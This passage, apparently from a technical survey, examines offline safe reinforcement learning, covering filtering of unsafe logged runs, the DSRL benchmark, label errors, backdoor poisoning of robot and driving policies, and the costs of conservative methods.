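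### Deleting the unsafe transitions

The most direct test of Corollary 2 uses Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with a separate cost signal. Li and colleagues took 16 of its offline datasets, which cover two robots, four tasks and two levels of difficulty. They deleted every transition with a nonzero cost, then trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest without changing either method. They compared both with the best specialized method for each dataset in a published benchmark. The specialized methods use all the data and take the cost limit as an input.

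The table gives normalized reward and normalized cost, averaged over the four datasets for each task:

| Task | ATAC: reward / cost | PSPI: reward / cost | Best specialized: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 0.01 / 1.05 | 0.03 / 1.12 | 0.16 / 1.51 |
| Goal | 0.47 / 1.31 | 0.42 / 1.32 | 0.46 / 1.00 |
| Push | 0.18 / 0.78 | 0.18 / 0.81 | 0.24 / 0.83 |
| Circle | 0.58 / 4.68 | 0.54 / 4.29 | 0.62 / 1.50 |

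ATAC stayed within the limit on nine datasets, PSPI on six, and the best specialized methods on seven. Li and colleagues call the performance comparable, which is reasonable for three of the four tasks, although ATAC earned almost no reward on the button tasks. The circle tasks are a clear failure, with costs of up to six times the limit. Li and colleagues suggest that safe behavior is hard to learn from these datasets, since the specialized methods struggle too, but those methods' average cost was a third of ATAC's. In the circle tasks, the robot earns reward for going around a circle that extends past the permitted area, so the reward directly favors the deleted transitions.

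Even the successful policies were less safe than the corollary predicts. The filtered data contain no costly transitions, so a policy that stayed within them would have a cost of zero. ATAC's best result was 0.51, a total cost of about 17 per run, and all 16 of its policies regularly left the data. The researchers also used the measured cost to choose the settings, preferring a safe policy wherever they found one.

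When outcomes are random, deleting the bad ones can also make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose 100 drivers overtake on the same blind bend and one of them crashes. If someone deletes the crash, the maneuver remains in the support, but the log now shows 99 overtakes and no crashes. This breaks the theorem's assumption that logged outcomes follow the true probabilities. Deleting all 100 overtakes would be safer, but someone would first have to recognize the maneuver as the hazard.

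*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) offers related evidence. Its method sorts whole logged runs into desirable and undesirable ones and normally learns from both. When trained on only the desirable runs, it still reached high rewards with relatively low costs. Training on only the undesirable runs gave very low rewards and sometimes very high costs.

### Where the safety information comes from

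None of the methods used a cost signal in training, but each experiment includes a judgment about what counts as bad. The Hopper simulator effectively defines danger by ending a run when the body is too low, tilts too far or has a joint moving too fast. Li and colleagues then had to delete the final transitions, since otherwise, as they put it, "the agent can stay within support by falling". In Meta-World they instead marked the endings as permanent, because there an ending means success. A person has to decide which treatment is right, since it can't be determined just from the fact that a run ended. In Safety Gymnasium, the cost labels themselves determined which transitions to delete.

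So the dataset, rather than the training objective, supplies the safety information. The title of an earlier workshop version, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Implicit Human Bias in Data* (2023), refers to this directly. The claim that offline learning is "intrinsically safe" is much too strong if it implies that nobody has to supply safety information.

Still, moving the label has advantages. A method that needs only safe data avoids collecting the examples of harm that a cost signal requires. Li and colleagues point to medicine, where nobody should harm patients to produce negative examples. The summary page *Survival Instinct in Offline RL* adds that people often intervene for safety while collecting data. An intervention can also cover hazards that nobody has listed. A safety driver who takes the wheel whenever something feels wrong cuts the recording short without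 naming the danger, and a sufficiently pessimistic method can learn to avoid whatever led up to the intervention. This is the best argument for an implicit mechanism, though this protection extends only to dangers that the driver notices in time.

In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, James and colleagues (2025) use the same approach, but the safety information enters at a different point. Simulated diabetes patients adjust an insulin controller by labeling past data with their preferences. To keep bad labels from producing dangerous doses, the researchers hold the new policy close to an earlier one, which they trained on an established measure of medical risk. The earlier policy's safety therefore came from an explicit signal.

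Some researchers treat the finding mainly as a flaw in the benchmarks. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) argue that D4RL can't properly test methods that learn a reward from human comparisons, because a policy may do well there with a completely wrong reward. On datasets they built to avoid this problem, existing methods failed to learn many of the tasks even with a large number of comparisons.

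The effect also has limits in traffic data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) compared several ways of labeling rewards for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Simple labels were sufficient in easy scenes, but the car needed more meaningful rewards when something hid the pedestrian from view. The results again depended on the method. CQL was very sensitive to how much of the view was blocked, and another method, BPPO, learned to drive aggressively.

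### When the bias is negative

Li and colleagues warn that the bias in a dataset may conflict with what the user wants, in which case even the right reward would not produce the right behavior. They give gender and racial bias as examples and note that relabeling the data with a different reward can't easily correct them. If the data determine the behavior more than the reward does, which is what protected Hopper from a wrong reward, a good reward can't do much to correct for bad data.

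Length bias can also be reversed. In an intensive care unit, records end early for patients who recover quickly, while patients who do badly may stay for weeks. If discharge is logged only as the end of a record, a pessimistic method gives it the same low value as the lava and learns to prefer treatments that keep patients in the unit. Marking discharge as a success would fix this, but death also ends the record, so someone has to label the two differently.

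## What happens when the logged behavior is itself unsafe?

Keeping a policy close to the log does not prevent tailgating if the recorded drivers tailgated. KL divergence, MMD and squared distance depend only on the actions and their frequencies, so a dangerous action that makes up half of the log counts the same as a harmless one that makes up the other half. Only the reward or a separate cost signal can distinguish them.

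How much unsafe behavior the learned policy retains depends on how common that behavior is in the log, whether the reward favors it, and whether the method constrains the policy's distribution or only its support.

### Four kinds of log

In an invented traffic state, every recorded driver either kept a safe gap or tailgated. The critic's values for the two actions differ by 2 points, and the divergence penalty has weight $\lambda = 1$. Tailgating has the higher value if the reward counts only progress, but keeping the gap does if the reward also penalizes near-collisions. The table shows how often the new policy tailgates under a KL penalty and under an exact support limit, which allows it to take the highest-valued logged action every time.

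| Log | Tailgating in the log | KL penalty, reward favors tailgating | KL penalty, reward penalizes it | Support limit, reward favors tailgating | Support limit, reward penalizes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly unsafe | 90% | 98.5% | 54.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Mixed | 50% | 88.1% | 11.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Mostly safe, with rare rewarding violations | 1% | 6.9% | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Poisoned, in the states the attacker chose | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

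When most of the logged behavior is unsafe, the KL penalty preserves much of it. Even when the reward penalizes tailgating, the policy tailgates 55% of the time, because avoiding such a common action would greatly increase its divergence from the log. The support limit eliminates tailgating, as long as a few drivers kept a safe gap and the critic estimates the value of that choice correctly. If every driver tailgated, neither constraint would allow the policy to do anything else.

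When a log mixes safe and unsafe behavior, staying close to it can conflict with a safety limit. In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) argue that there may be no policy that satisfies both a cost limit and an ordinary divergence constraint. Suppose half of the logged runs have a total cost of 10, the other half cost 60, and the limit on average cost is 20. To meet the limit, a policy has to reduce the share of costly runs from 50% to 20%, which takes a divergence of at least 0.19 nats over the whole run. If 90% of the logged runs are costly, it takes at least 1.36 nats. In either case, if the constraint allows less divergence than this, no policy can meet the cost limit.

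The ranking reverses when the log is mostly safe but contains a few violations that earned high reward. The KL penalty then limits tailgating to 6.9%, while the support limit allows the policy to tailgate constantly. The reward is also least reliable in this case, because the few logged violations may not include a crash, which would leave the critic trained only on the faster progress. CQL's tendency to suppress rare actions is useful here.

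In a poisoned log, someone has altered entries on purpose. A typical attack adds an unusual pattern, called a trigger, to the recorded state and pairs it with a harmful action and a high reward. The altered entries may be only a few percent of the log, but the trigger appears almost nowhere else, so nearly every logged action in states with the trigger is the harmful one. A method that stays close to the data will therefore tend to take that action in those states.

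### The DSRL benchmark

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides the standard measurements. Its benchmark, DSRL, contains more than 75,000 logged runs from 38 simulated tasks, each with a separate cost signal. The tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, BulletSafetyGym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. For the robot tasks, the researchers trained safe reinforcement learning algorithms online under varying cost limits, pooled the runs, and thinned out near-duplicates. In MetaDrive, they varied how aggressively a rule-based driver behaved. The logs therefore include both careful and reckless runs by design.

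They tested each method with three cost limits and three random seeds per task, and ran each policy for 20 episodes. In Safety Gymnasium the limits were 20, 40 and 80 cost units per run. The table below shows normalized reward and normalized cost, where a cost above 1 is unsafe. The first column covers the 15 Safety Gymnasium tasks in the paper's main results.

| Method (reward / cost) | Safety Gymnasium, 15 tasks | Safety Gymnasium, all 21 | BulletSafetyGym, 8 tasks | MetaDrive, 9 tasks |
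|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all runs | 0.34 / 2.30 | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| Cloning, safe runs only | 0.27 / 0.60 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| BCQ with a cost multiplier | 0.41 / 2.88 | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| BEAR with a cost multiplier | 0.40 / 2.06 | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |

The two cloned policies provide the cleanest evidence on this question because they used the same method and differed only in their data. Cloning all the runs kept the average cost within the limit on 7 of the 38 tasks, while cloning only the safe runs did so on 31. So staying close to a log can produce a fairly safe policy or a very unsafe one, depending on what the log contains. The safer policy also had a lower reward on the 15 tasks, 0.27 instead of 0.34.

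The averages overstate the typical failure, however. On one task, where a running robot must obey a speed limit, the clone of all runs had a normalized cost of 13.1. Its average is 2.30 over all 15 tasks but 1.53 without that one, and the median task has a cost of 1.05, barely over the limit. The result also depends on which limit is chosen, since a normalized cost of 2.30 corresponds to about 79 cost units per run, which is four times the tightest limit and just within the loosest.

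"Safe" is also a weaker standard here than on a road. A run counts as safe if its total cost stays under the limit, so at a limit of 20 the filter accepts runs with up to 20 units of violations. A policy with a normalized cost of 0.60 at that limit still incurs 12 units per run.

The figures for BCQ and BEAR are harder to interpret because both versions include a cost term. They train a second critic to predict cost and multiply its estimate by a weight that rises while the predicted cost exceeds the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute the erratic results of such methods to errors in the cost critic, since underestimating the cost almost removes the penalty and overestimating it makes the policy too cautious. A cost of 2.88 could therefore come from staying close to unsafe data, from pursuing reward, or from a faulty cost estimate.

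Results for plain BCQ, BEAR, CQL, IQL and TD3+BC would help separate these causes, but DSRL has none. These methods have no cost term, so nothing would push them away from violations that earn reward. They could plausibly be less safe than cloning where the risky runs earn the most reward.

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reported the same pattern earlier. Cloning safe runs gave safe policies on every task, while BCQ and BEAR with cost multipliers failed on most. Another baseline, a sequence model that predicts actions from a requested reward and cost, learned to collect reward but ignored the requested cost. On one task it earned more reward than the best logged run, at an extremely high cost. Labeling violations therefore isn't enough if the method doesn't use the labels properly.

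DSRL also tested how the mix of rewards and costs in a log affects safety. For a "tempting" dataset, the researchers discarded the high-reward half of the low-cost runs, so that the highest-reward examples left were mostly dangerous. Policies trained on it usually had high rewards and high costs in BulletSafetyGym. Discarding the high-reward half of the high-cost runs tended to lower costs. A log that mixes cautious but unproductive driving with fast, reckless driving is thus especially hazardous, even if most of its runs are safe.

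The benchmark is still in use, but newer figures may not be comparable with older ones. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses limits of 10 in Safety Gymnasium and 5 in the other two simulators. A policy with a cost of 79 units per run would score 7.9 under the new Safety Gymnasium limit.

### When the labels are wrong

Filtering a log requires trustworthy labels. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by relabeling 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost runs as low-cost and high-reward. This imitates dangerous runs that were recorded wrongly or went well by luck. Several methods deteriorated sharply. CPQ, the algorithm that Xu and colleagues propose, was among the worst affected, with substantially lower reward and higher cost on the Safety Gymnasium tasks.

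Such errors affect a clone trained only on the runs labeled safe, but not a clone of the whole log, which is trained without the labels. Filtering becomes less reliable as the share of unsafe runs in the log grows. If half of the runs are unsafe and 10% of those are labeled safe, about 9% of the runs that pass the filter are unsafe. If 90% of the runs are unsafe, the same error rate makes 47% of the filtered data unsafe.

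### Deliberately poisoned logs

Poisoning is a practical concern because developers often train on datasets that other people collected and published. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) altered 10% of the data for three simulated robots and a lane-keeping task in a driving simulator, then trained nine methods on the altered logs. Without the trigger, the policies performed only 3.4% worse on average, so ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the problem. The table shows how much performance fell when the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, which is 2% of a robot run and about 10% of a driving run.

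| Method | Hopper | Halfcheetah | Walker2d | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 86% | 41% | 76% | 36% |
| BCQ | 58% | 52% | 62% | 54% |
| BEAR | 62% | 79% | 50% | 53% |
| CQL | 48% | 59% | 55% | 36% |
| IQL | 80% | 59% | 64% | 9% |
| TD3+BC | 86% | 53% | 77% | 32% |
| Average of all nine | 63% | 54% | 65% | 47% |

No method was immune, and none was consistently the most resistant. CQL did comparatively well on Hopper but worse than cloning on Halfcheetah. IQL lost only 9% of its reward in the driving task but 80% on Hopper. The study had no separate cost signal, but a collision in the driving task brings a negative reward and ends the run, so part of the loss there reflects harm.

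Further training on clean data barely helped. It changed performance under the trigger by between −0.9% and 8.1%, depending on the task. This is what one would expect from the missing-correction problem, since clean data contain almost no triggered states and so give the critic nothing to correct its values there. Two standard techniques for finding altered entries also did poorly, with average F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.34 across the four tasks. (An F1 score combines the share of flagged entries that are really altered with the share of altered entries that the technique finds, and a perfect score is 1.)

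Pessimistic methods such as CQL assign low values to actions unlike anything in the log, which might offer some defense against crude attacks that use such actions. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks that avoid this defense by keeping the harmful actions near the logged ones. The attacks altered 5% of the data. On Walker2d, CQL's return fell from 3,430 without the attack's trigger to 452 when the trigger appeared at every tenth step. IQL's fell from 1,429 to 141 and BCQ's from 2,035 to 372.

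CQL's return depended heavily on how often the trigger appeared. When it appeared every twentieth step, the return was still 3,166, so the robot could apparently recover from isolated bad actions. To get the larger effect, an attacker has to interfere with the robot's observations 100 times in 1,000 steps. Which entries the attacker changed also mattered. When a random 5% of entries were changed, the return under the more frequent trigger was 2,972, so accidental corruption of the same size is likely to do much less damage than a planned attack.

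Filtering by reward or cost doesn't remove altered entries, because those entries have favorable labels. Knowing who recorded the data and whether anyone could have changed them since is probably better protection than any choice of regularizer.

### Removing the unsafe runs

If a log contains unsafe behavior but is accurately labeled, the simplest remedy is to delete the runs whose total cost exceeds the limit. This requires knowing the total cost of every run and choosing the limit before training.

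Whole-run filtering has two weaknesses besides labeling errors. First, it can keep runs that were safe only by luck. In several Safety Gymnasium tasks the starting layout is random, and Liu and colleagues note that some runs begin with a clear path to the goal, which the robot can follow without any violation. A filter keeps those runs, although they contain little information about how to avoid an obstacle. Second, it discards the good parts of unsafe runs. A driver who ran one red light may have driven perfectly for the rest of the trip. Xu and colleagues argue that losing high-reward steps makes the filtered policy worse than necessary, and that a better method would combine the good parts of safe and unsafe runs.

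Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, try to get more out of the runs that remain. Their method, B2R, builds on sequence models that receive a remaining cost budget at each step. When someone deploys such a model with a budget of 20, it imitates logged runs that cost about 20, and there may be few of those. B2R first deletes every run above the limit $\kappa$. It then adds the unused budget to the remaining cost $\hat C_t$ of each surviving run $\tau$, whose total cost is $C(\tau)$:

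$$\hat C'_t = \hat C_t + \big(\kappa - C(\tau)\big).$$

With a limit of 20, a run that cost 5 now starts with a budget of 20 and ends with 15 left. Every safe run becomes an example of how to act with a budget of 20, and the recorded states and actions stay the same. The method needs the cost of each step as well as the total.

B2R stayed within the limits on 35 of DSRL's 38 tasks. On the Safety Gymnasium tasks it averaged a reward of 0.42 and a cost of 0.73, compared with 0.34 and 0.75 for cloning the safe runs, so the gain is mostly in reward. Its failures included both car versions of the circle task, with costs of 2.14 and 1.90. Cloning the safe runs also failed there, at 1.38 and 3.38, as did the policies that Li and colleagues trained after deleting the costly steps from the circle datasets. Small copying errors probably carry the cloned car out of the permitted area, since cloning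 doesn't train it to pursue reward.

Su and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee, but it is weak for long runs. It says that the total cost stays within the limit with probability at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{(\delta - \sigma H)^2}{2 H C_{\max}^2}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin, $\sigma$ the error in predicting each step's cost, $H$ the number of steps and $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step. Take a run of 1,000 steps, a highest cost of 1 per step and a limit of 20. Even with perfect predictions and a margin as large as the limit itself, the guaranteed probability is only 18%. B2R's good record is an experimental result.

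### Learning from the unsafe runs

Deleted runs contain information about what to avoid, and some methods use it. A naive method would imitate the good runs and minimize the log-probability of the actions in the bad ones. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* explains that this makes training unstable because a logarithm has no lower bound. Reducing an action's probability from 1% to 0.5% improves the objective as much as reducing it from 100% to 50%, so the objective can keep improving without limit as the probability approaches zero.

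The method in that paper, TraC, avoids this by turning the task into classification. It marks the best-rewarded safe runs as desirable, and all unsafe runs plus the worst-rewarded safe ones as undesirable. Each run gets the score

$$\psi(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t\,\alpha \log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a clone of the whole log. The score is positive if the new policy would take the run's actions more often than the clone does. Training converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 and pushes it up for desirable runs and down for undesirable ones. Once an undesirable run has a low probability, pushing it further gains almost nothing.

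TraC needs the total reward and cost of each run, as well as the cost limit. Its average cost was 0.92 in Safety Gymnasium, 0.52 in BulletSafetyGym and 0.55 in MetaDrive, and it stayed within the limit on every task in the last two. Its labels apply to whole runs, so if one crash makes a 200-step run undesirable, training also discourages the other 199 steps, even though they were harmless. This effect should be partly offset when the same harmless steps also occur in desirable runs.

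An ablation of TraC complicates the case against staying close to an unsafe log. Without the pretrained clone, the average cost on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks rose from 0.52 to 2.71 and the reward fell from 0.61 to 0.12. The clone had learned from all the runs, including the unsafe ones, yet it made the final policy safer on average. It provided basic competence, such as how to control a drone, and training on the labels then moved the policy away from the clone's unsafe behavior. In three tasks, removing the clone lowered the cost, but it also lowered the reward, to zero in one of them. TraC uses the clone both as the policy's starting point and as the comparison in the score, and the ablation doesn't show which matters more.

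### A few marked examples

Measuring the cost of every step may be impossible when nobody can define the hazard precisely. It is often easier to identify some runs that went badly, such as those that ended in an accident. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses a small set of these "non-preferred" runs and a large unlabeled log, and needs no cost or reward for individual steps.

Some of the unlabeled runs are bad too, so SafeMIL compares groups. It draws $K$ runs from the marked set and $K$ from the unlabeled log, and trains a network to assign a higher total cost to the marked group. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the log is safe, the unlabeled group contains at least one safe run with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, five runs are enough to reach 97%, but when $\alpha$ is 0.1, reaching 95% takes 29 runs. This reasoning also requires the bad runs to all have similar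 costs.

The final policy is cloned from the logged runs, each weighted by $\exp(-\hat C/\beta)$, where $\hat C$ is the run's estimated cost. With $\beta = 5$, a run with an estimated cost of 5 counts about 20 times as much as one with an estimated cost of 20. The unsafe runs stay in the data but have little influence. Burnwal and colleagues report a median safety result 3.7 times better than that of the best competing method across their tasks.

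A follow-up by Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), *OSIL*, drops the assumption that every run is either clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and adds a learned cost estimate to ordinary cloning. On six DSRL tasks, plain cloning of the mixed log again gave high rewards and high costs, while OSIL was nearly as safe as a method that had the true costs. On the task where the researchers varied the number of marked runs, OSIL's results worsened as that number fell from 50 to 5, which they explain by saying that fewer examples cover fewer kinds of bad behavior. This is a general limit of marking, because a hazard gets no penalty if it appears in none of the marked runs and doesn't resemble one that does.

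*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) requires more knowledge and uses expert demonstrations as well as undesirable ones, such as unsafe lane changes, which a driving policy should never copy. The expert demonstrations help because marking a lane change as bad doesn't show the policy which alternative was good.

All these remedies select from behavior already in the log. If 90% of the runs are unsafe, deleting them leaves 10% of the data, and in DSRL's experiments with smaller datasets, most methods scored worse on safety. Reweighting keeps more of the data but can only favor the least dangerous runs. If nobody in the log kept a safe gap, filtering and reweighting can't supply an example of it, and the developer has to collect new data or take the safe behavior from another source.

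## What does conservatism cost when the logged behavior is poor?

Logged behavior can be harmless but still poor. If most of the recorded drivers hesitated at every merge, a policy that stays close to their behavior will hesitate too. The policy usually loses reward as a result, and sometimes it also loses the ability to avoid harm. How much it loses depends on how the method measures closeness to the logged behavior and how strongly it enforces that closeness.

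### A ceiling on improvement

In any one state, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the highest and lowest values of the available actions. A policy improves on the log by moving probability from worse actions to better ones, and moving all of it gains at most $\Delta$. The amount of probability moved is the *total variation distance*, $\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_a|\pi(a|s)-\pi_\beta(a|s)|$. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the KL divergence $D$, so

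$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[Q]\big| \;\le\; \Delta\cdot\mathrm{TV} \;\le\; \Delta\sqrt{D/2}.$$

A limit of 0.02 nats prevents a bad critic from lowering the expected value by more than a tenth of $\Delta$, but it also prevents a good critic from raising it by more than that.

Suppose 98% of the recorded drivers hesitated at a merge, for a value of 10, and 2% merged smoothly, for a value of 20. The log's average value is 10.2, so a policy that always merged smoothly would gain 9.8. The table compares Pinsker's upper bound on the gain with the exact maximum, calculated with the same two-group method used earlier to bound rare harms.

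| KL limit (nats) | Pinsker's ceiling on the gain | Largest possible gain | Smooth merges at that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 10.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 27.4% |
| 1 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 42.7% |
| 2 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 67.1% |
| 3.91 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 100% |

The bound from Pinsker's inequality is loose because it doesn't account for how rare the better action is. At a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, the policy can achieve only about a quarter of the available improvement, even with a perfect critic. An exact support constraint doesn't limit the improvement here, because the smooth merge appears in the logged data and the policy is allowed to choose it every time.

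The formal ceiling is much weaker over a whole run. Dong and colleagues cite a bound of $2\gamma\bar r/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, where $\bar r$ is the largest possible reward. At a discount factor of 0.95, this is $760\,\bar r$ times the distance, but the returns of any two policies can differ by at most $40\,\bar r$. The bound is therefore informative only for distances below about 5%, which Pinsker's inequality guarantees only if the divergence is below 0.006 nats. Small departures from the logged behavior can add up to a large improvement or a large risk over many steps.

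### What happens as the data get worse

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) tested CQL on mixtures of expert and random data for two simulated robots, Walker2d and Halfcheetah. Each dataset had a million steps, of which 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% were random. CQL's score fell on both robots as the random share rose, although even the datasets that were 90% random contained 100,000 expert steps each.

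Some of that decline could come from having fewer expert examples. But the researchers' own variant of CQL declined much more slowly on the same logs, so at least part of it comes from CQL itself. Their variant groups similar entries, gives the rarer groups more weight in training, and raises the values of logged actions more than CQL does. On the standard medium Hopper data, it scored 96.8, compared with 58.0 for CQL. The extra increase has to be set carefully, because when it was too large, the value estimates tended toward infinity and the robots got almost no reward.

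Methods that penalize the policy directly are similarly dependent on the data. *B3C* (2025) examines a version of TD3+BC for several cooperating agents and finds that it scores only slightly above the average return in the logged data. Weakening the penalty sometimes helped, but training often failed to converge.

*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) finds that in job scheduling, a method trained on random schedules can beat one trained on good but narrow ones, so low quality is not always the obstacle. Random schedules show the results of a wider range of choices, which makes a pessimistic method less likely to undervalue useful alternatives. The advantage shrank or reversed when the log lacked complete runs or the reward didn't track the real objective. Random choices are also harmless in a scheduling program, whereas steering a car at random to collect data would be dangerous.

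### One penalty for every state

In real logs, behavior varies more in some situations than in others. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, for example, but merging styles vary widely. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows why this is hard for a method with a single penalty weight.

Their illustration is a maze with narrow hallways and wide rooms. The logged behavior consistently moves toward the goal in the hallways, where any other move hits a wall, but wanders in the rooms. CQL and advantage-weighted regression were each tuned with test runs, but no single setting worked in both places. They copied the wandering and got stuck in the rooms, and with weaker penalties they left the rooms but hit the hallway walls.

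Singh and colleagues also prove a limit on improvement that holds even for the best possible penalty weight. The limit depends on how unevenly the new policy departs from the logged behavior across states, with rarely visited states counting more. When the departures are very uneven, guaranteeing a given safety margin requires a heavy penalty, which caps the improvement. "Safety" here again means not earning much less than the behavior policy.

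The proposed remedy, ReDS, changes which values CQL lowers. It trains a second policy to find actions that are common in the log but have low value, then lowers the values of both those actions and the ones the main policy prefers. In the rooms, the policy can then choose the few good moves. In the hallways, where most logged moves are good, it stays close to the data. ReDS solved the maze in 80% of attempts.

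On larger mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, ReDS scored 73 and 53 on the two most uneven logs, against 55 and 42 for CQL. Results were mixed on two less uneven logs, where ReDS scored 74 and 45 and CQL scored 73 and 50. BEAR, which also tries to keep the policy within the support of the logged data, scored zero on all four, so choosing the right kind of constraint isn't enough. The researchers trained each method three times and chose the best checkpoint by testing.

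### Methods that loosen the penalty

*Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) limits how far the critic lowers its value estimates for unlogged actions. CQL can push these estimates down indefinitely, while Mildly Conservative Q-learning (MCQ) trains them toward a target slightly below the value of the best logged action. This keeps unlogged actions from becoming the top choice without lowering the estimates for nearby logged actions.

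In the idealized version of MCQ, the learned policy's return is at least that of the behavior policy. The corresponding guarantee for a policy with a KL limit of $\epsilon$ allows its return to fall below the behavior policy's by an amount proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. Both guarantees are worst-case bounds, so comparing them doesn't show that MCQ usually has a higher return. Lyu and colleagues report that MCQ scores better than earlier methods on most simulated-robot tasks, especially with data from non-experts.

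The practical version of MCQ draws $N$ actions from a model of the log and uses the highest value among them as the target for unlogged actions. At the merge, ten draws include the smooth merge 18% of the time, so an unlogged action gets an average target of about 11.8. That is below the 20 for merging smoothly but above the 10 for hesitating. MCQ thus ranks unlogged actions below the best logged action but not necessarily below the others, so an untested swerve can rank above hesitating, which nearly every driver did.

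Shimizu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, penalize only actions that are farther than a threshold from the nearest logged action in the same state. Closer actions keep the value that the network infers from their neighbors. They prove that this gives tighter lower bounds on value than CQL does, provided the network's errors near the data are small. That condition fails in the earlier example of the fallen branch. Steering straight at the branch is only 0.2 radians from what the drivers did, so any threshold above 0.2 leaves that action unpenalized.

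*Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) gives each state its own penalty strength and applies the constraint only to actions from runs with high returns. The constraint therefore doesn't pull the policy toward actions from poor runs. This also makes the method depend more on the reward, since a reckless run with a high return still counts as a good example.

*Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* limits how many times per run the policy may depart from the log. The critic takes the remaining budget $b$ as an extra input, and its target is

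$$r + \gamma\max\Big\{\max_{a'}Q(s',a',b-1),\;\; \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\beta}\big[Q(s',a',b)\big]\Big\}.$$

The first option takes the best available action and uses one departure from the budget. The second follows the behavior policy and leaves the budget unchanged. When the budget reaches zero, only the second remains. On the simulated robots, behavior cloning with just one well-placed departure worked surprisingly well, which suggests that a few decisions account for much of the gap between a mediocre policy and a good one.

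Unlike a penalty, a budget also limits risk over a whole run. If each departure has at most a 1% chance of causing harm, either directly or through its later effects, a budget of five departures adds at most 5 percentage points to the total risk, however long the run. But the budget doesn't limit how extreme a departure can be, so a single one, such as a swerve into oncoming traffic, can still cause a crash.

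Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, drop the penalty. They train 100 models of the environment on the log, then train the policy in all of them. The policy's actions depend on what has happened so far in a run, so it can infer which model fits and adapt.

The simplest test has two slot machines. The log covers only one, which pays out half the time. A method with a strong enough uncertainty penalty plays that machine for all 100 rounds, even if the other one always pays. The adaptive policy tries the unknown machine briefly, then plays whichever is better. If the unknown machine is worse, the policy wastes a few rounds. On a road or in a hospital, however, trying an unknown action may cause harm.

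### Is the critic the problem, or the policy?

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) separately varied how much data the critic and the policy received. They found that the step that turns values into a policy often affected results more than how the critic learned the values, although researchers usually blame poor results on an inaccurate critic.

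Advantage-weighted regression, a form of imitation, often left much of the critic's information unused. Directly maximizing the critic's value with an imitation penalty did as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. On one running task, with the same type of critic, direct maximization scored 131 and regression scored 78. However, direct maximization offers weaker protection because it moves the policy toward actions the critic rates highly, which may not be in the log.

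Park and colleagues also found that policies were often close to optimal in states like those in the training data but failed in unfamiliar states they reached after deployment. Data that cover more states would fix this, even if the logged behavior is poor, but a weaker penalty would not.

*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the critic to choose actions but not to train the policy. The method clones the logged behavior, freezes the clone, samples $N$ actions from it at each step, and takes the one the critic scores highest. This is BCQ without the adjustment step. Over 30 goal-reaching tasks, it raised the average success rate with an IQL critic from 47.9% to 68.5%, and even an ordinary Q-learning critic worked well. The advantage may depend on the task, since Park and colleagues found that a similar approach scored 24 against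 direct maximization's 17 on one maze, but 89 against 131 on the running task.

As with BCQ, a few proposals usually miss a rare good action, but sampling more makes it more likely that the selected action is one whose value the critic overestimates.

### When caution is the hazard

The losses discussed so far have been in reward, such as a slower trip or a lower score. A policy can also lose the means of avoiding harm.

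Suppose no driver in the log ever braked harder than 3 m/s², because nothing ever required it. An obstacle then appears 40 meters ahead of a car traveling at 20 m/s, with no room to steer around it. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car in 25 meters. At 3 m/s², stopping would take 67 meters, so the car hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s, about 46 km/h. A policy confined to the log's support can't brake hard enough, even if its critic correctly estimates the value of doing so.

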